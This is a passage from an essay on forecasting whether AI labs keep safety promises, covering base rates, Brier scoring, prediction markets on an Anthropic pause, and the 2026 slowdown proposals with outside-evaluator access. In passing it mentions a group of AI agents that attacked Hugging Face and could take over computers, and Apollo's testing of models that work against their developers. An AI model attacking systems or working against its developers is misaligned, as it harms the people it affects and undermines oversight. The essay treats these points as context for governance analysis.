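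A forecaster can avoid counting a fact twice by listing every fact and assigning each to one step. A past pause, for example, belongs in the record, and it still counts only once if the company later mentions it in an essay about its principles.

### What forecasting research supports

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told a story that shows the value of starting a forecast from similar cases. He was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that roughly 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, and the book ended up taking eight years.

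Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple statistical rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of the experts. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues later ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They gave some randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training that included how to find comparison classes. The training improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, but it taught several skills at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparison classes. Forecasters who mentioned comparison classes when explaining their answers also tended to do better.

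Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, and many were about events with a long history, such as elections. It is much less clear that the same habits help with rare or unprecedented events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments) about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap, and nobody can score the forecasts in time to learn from them.

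Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. That result alone could be an unlikely event that happened, but the superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on other tests. Base rates from a slower period can mislead when the technology is speeding up, and there are hardly any precedents for a lab crossing its own danger threshold. The 30% in the Larch example is still a better starting point than a guess based on Larch alone, but a forecaster should revise it readily once better cases turn up.

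### Scoring forecasts

The tournament used the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, a common version is

score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. If Larch goes ahead with the release, the 29% forecast scores 0.08 and the 53% forecast scores 0.28. If Larch holds back, they score 0.50 and 0.22.

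Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 29% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 29%, 0.25 by reporting 50% to look balanced, and 0.29 by reporting 0% to look tough.

One result can't show which forecaster was better, though. If the true chance were 29%, it would take nearly 60 similar but independent questions to be reasonably sure that 29% was a better forecast than 53%. For rare events, it would take more than a thousand questions to tell a forecaster who always says 3% from one who always says 1%, even if 3% were exactly right.

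Forecasters can build a track record that can be scored by also answering smaller questions, such as whether a lab will publish its next risk report on time. But someone who is good at predicting routine reports may be no better than anyone else at predicting a costly pause, for the same reasons that a lab's conduct when stakes are low may not predict its conduct when they are high.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

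Even when there will be only one outcome, people can write down beforehand what it would show. In April 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, Mowshowitz predicted that the company would keep using its rivals' conduct as an excuse. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if a long and costly pause ever came, and he asked readers to remind him if he failed to do so.

Few commentators risk being shown wrong like this, and it makes Mowshowitz's criticism more useful. But he didn't say how long a delay had to be or how much the company had to give up, so people could argue about whether Anthropic's six-week delay in November meant he owed an admission. The delay would have counted if he had specified "at least 30 days, on its most capable model". He might reasonably prefer a stricter test, since a company can delay for six weeks without giving up much, but if he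 had specified one, readers could have judged it before they knew the result.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI labs, proposed a different standard. He wrote that he had never trusted Anthropic's policy, and that people should judge his cynicism only by how things end up, not by promises a company has yet to act on. That is sensible, because a company may not do what it has announced. But the rule needs a deadline to be fair to both sides. Without one, a cynic could always say that the outcome isn't settled, even if a lab pauses this year.

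Giving a cynic credit for a correct prediction also requires a record of what they said at the time. In the online discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, one reader wanted to credit Yudkowsky for calling the policy empty and asked where he had said so in advance. A dated forecast with a probability would have answered the question. It would also have shown how confident he was, which matters because someone who expects every promise to fail will often be right without being able to tell a good promise from a bad one.

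### A market on whether Anthropic would pause

The argument about Anthropic's first safety policy produced a dated forecast. Evan Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force the company to pause. Oliver Habryka doubted it and set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them…*, people bet on whether the policy's security rules would make the company stop developing more powerful models for a month or longer.

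An early 2025 copy of the market shows a price of 21%. The price had fallen to 11% by that autumn, and in April 2026 Mowshowitz reported that it was close to zero. The market was small and involved no real money, so the exact prices deserve little weight. The market's wording is more instructive because traders found several problems with it.

One trader worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on, which would count as a yes. The same trader put the chance of a pause long enough to deal properly with the danger at about 5%. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. Habryka replied that a pause under clearly stronger new commitments could still count. If they were merely different, he would answer no, because the old ones would have turned out not to matter.

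Given that reply, the question was on course to resolve no after the February 2026 rewrite, even if Anthropic later paused for another reason. The November delay lasted more than a month, and Anthropic made it largely to protect its models from theft, which was the subject of the original commitments. It probably still wouldn't count, because those commitments no longer existed and so couldn't have caused it. The market was a reasonable test of whether the 2023 promise would bind Anthropic, but a price near zero was not a forecast that Anthropic would never slow down.

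Habryka and Hubinger were to judge the result together, and if they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn. By late 2026 one of the five, Holden Karnofsky, had led Anthropic's rewrite, and another, Paul Christiano, sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A question that may stay open for years should have judges who are unlikely to join one of the labs, or a rule that leaves little to their judgement.

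Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, copied from the forecasting site Metaculus, allowed a pause of any length, but required a lab to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. If the deadline had been later, OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 would probably still have failed that test, but its September pause might have passed despite lasting less than a week. Habryka's one-month minimum would have ruled out both.

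### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of both companies proposed slowing down, which gives a forecaster real statements to work with.

#### Amodei's plan and the outside evaluators

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. He stressed that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that the company had done so, not halting training.

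His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to extend the limits worldwide. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments, so Anthropic could support them, sincerely or not, and never have to slow down.

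The promise about evaluators was specific and within the company's power, so a forecaster should have expected Anthropic to keep it, and it quickly did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but kept the right to remove information in narrow categories, such as customers' data. METR may say whether it thinks each removal was justified.

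The terms look less generous when compared with METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment, and most of the key evidence was redacted as a result. Either the narrower terms didn't apply to that assessment, or in practice they let Anthropic remove more than their wording suggested.

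Altman made the same promise as Amodei on 12 September, so the two labs can be compared more directly than usual. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

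OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the pledge to work with outside evaluators that it and other AI companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true but noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Since these agreements cover only a first phase, OpenAI could still deliver what Altman promised. As of early December, the record shows that the other company kept the promise within about five weeks and that OpenAI kept a weaker version of it.

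This comparison should raise a forecast of how reliably Anthropic will keep its next promise about access. It should barely affect a forecast of whether the company would stop training a model, because office space and laptops for six people cost it very little. The evaluators matter more because they make outsiders more likely to learn of a breach.

Even outside testing helps only if a bad report has consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find. There are also doubts about the testers' independence. Olson reports that critics object to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*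 (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in that partnership over five years, so a forecaster should treat a favourable report from Accenture with some caution.

#### Altman and Brockman's limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that society limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

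They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word or word fragment is, on average, as uncertain as picking from eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures the week before. Four days after the essay, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its figures too. He welcomed a shared measure but saw serious drawbacks in this one. It covers only the first stage of training and misses the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Labs could also game it, or respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

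Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That describes the essay fairly, but it may be too harsh about the project, since both labs have now released data that companies rarely share.

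#### Applying the steps

OpenAI has no numerical limit yet, so it is better to ask a conditional question: "If OpenAI publishes a numerical limit and one of its models reaches it before the end of 2027, will OpenAI stop training more capable models for at least 30 days?" Without a better estimate, a forecaster might again start at 30%.

OpenAI's record includes the pauses and the cancelled release of August and September, which together get a ratio of perhaps 2. Altman and Brockman cite the September pause in their essay and say it came "at a real competitive cost". That pause is already counted in the record, so it can't also make their commitment more believable. The commitment has no number, checker or penalty, so a lab that would stop and a lab that wouldn't could both have written the essay, and the commitment might get a ratio of 1.1. If pressure from rivals and investors gets 0.5,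 the forecast is 32%.

The figure is hard to defend, but the exercise shows what would change it. If OpenAI set a limit, let an outside body decide when a model had reached it, and accepted a penalty for exceeding it, the commitment ratio might reasonably rise to 2 and the forecast to 46%.

Anthropic's own account of its past needs similar care. Amodei wrote in November that the company's record "validates the overall strategy" and that it had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. A forecaster should weigh the individual decisions rather than this summary. Mowshowitz adds that circumstances have sometimes forced Anthropic's decisions, for better or worse. A forced decision is weak evidence of what the company would do freely.

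#### Whether self-interest is a reason for doubt

Much of the distrust of these proposals was about motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's September essay appeared. Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but believed the proposals would be good for his business. Others, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

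ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Sarah Shoker, former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team. She argued that talk of threats to humanity distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's pause in training.

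These critics have good reason to doubt that the proposals reveal much about the labs' character. If a joint slowdown would protect the leading labs' position, even a careless one would endorse it. But if Sacks is right about the labs' motives, he should expect them to keep such an agreement, at least while they remain ahead, because a company is more likely to do what it says when doing so is profitable. A lab would be more likely to break the agreement if it fell behind or saw a chance to pull far ahead. A forecaster should therefore ask what each lab's interests would be when the limit applied, since they may be very different from its interests in September 2026.

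### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast doesn't settle what anyone should do, because that also depends on how much harm a breach would cause and what it would cost to guard against one. A check is worth paying for if

chance of breach × harm × share of the harm the check prevents > cost of the check

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will break a promise, and a breach would do harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, so a check that would reliably prevent it is well worth a burden of 5 on the same scale. Even a check that prevented only 60% of the harm would be worthwhile, since it would reduce the expected harm by 6. A company that keeps its word 90% of the time has a good record by most standards, and asking it to accept the check isn't an accusation. Airlines regularly test experienced pilots, including those who have never made a serious mistake.

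The calculation can also settle what to do when people disagree about the record. In the Larch example, the chance that the lab would fail to hold back a dangerous model was 71% with the weaker record and 47% with the stronger one. If the harm is 100 and a reliable check costs 5, the check is justified whenever that chance is above 5%. A regulator who accepts those values for harm and cost therefore doesn't need to decide which view of Larch's record is right.

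If a customer would lose only 10 from a breach, a 10% chance of one means an expected loss of 1, and the same check would waste money. If a breach would cause 1,000 in harm, the check would be worthwhile even for a company with a 1% chance of breaking its promise. A strong record can therefore justify lighter supervision when a breach would cause little harm, but not necessarily when it would cause a lot.

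This calculation leaves out another benefit of checks. An inspector who examines every release, including the ones where nothing went wrong, can count how many times something could have gone wrong. Most governance records lack that count. With it, forecasters can later give the company's own history more weight.

### How being judged changes what companies do

Companies read forecasts and criticism and adapt to them. If Larch knows that observers will count a 30-day delay as success, it can release the model on day 31 whether or not the model is safe. The Manifold trader had much the same worry about a token pause. Forecasters can reduce the problem by also asking what the lab fixed during the delay, although that requires more judgement than counting days.

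Changed promises are harder to judge. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should face consequences for dropping its promise to pause, even though it did so openly, and he complained that Karnofsky was treating the angry reaction as one more reason to avoid firm commitments. One of Mowshowitz's readers was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously. If critics behave this way, a lab's safest course is to promise nothing, or to stop following a rule without telling anyone.

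The earlier example of a lab deciding whether to make a promise shows why there is no easy answer. The promise brought $50 million of goodwill, and being caught breaking it cost $100 million. If an honest lab finds that its rule is unworkable, it can revise the rule openly and be criticised, or ignore it in secret. With a 20% chance of being caught, ignoring the rule has an expected cost of $20 million, so the lab will be open only if the criticism costs it less than that. But if withdrawing a promise costs less than $20 million, a dishonest lab can collect the $50 million of goodwill and withdraw the promise later.

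Criticism alone can't solve both problems without good auditing, but both become manageable if auditors raise the chance of exposure to 90%. Secretly ignoring the rule then has an expected cost of $90 million. If an open revision costs between $50 million and $90 million, honest labs will prefer to revise the rule openly, and dishonest labs will have no reason to make the promise.

Observers can't set the penalty for a revision so precisely, but they can criticise some revisions more harshly than others. A lab that announces a change a year before the rule would bind, explains what it learned and keeps the old protection in the meantime deserves much milder criticism than one that amends the rule days before a launch. A lab that quietly stops following its rule should face the harshest criticism, and critics who want to encourage candour need to put at least as much effort into looking for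 such cases as into announced changes.
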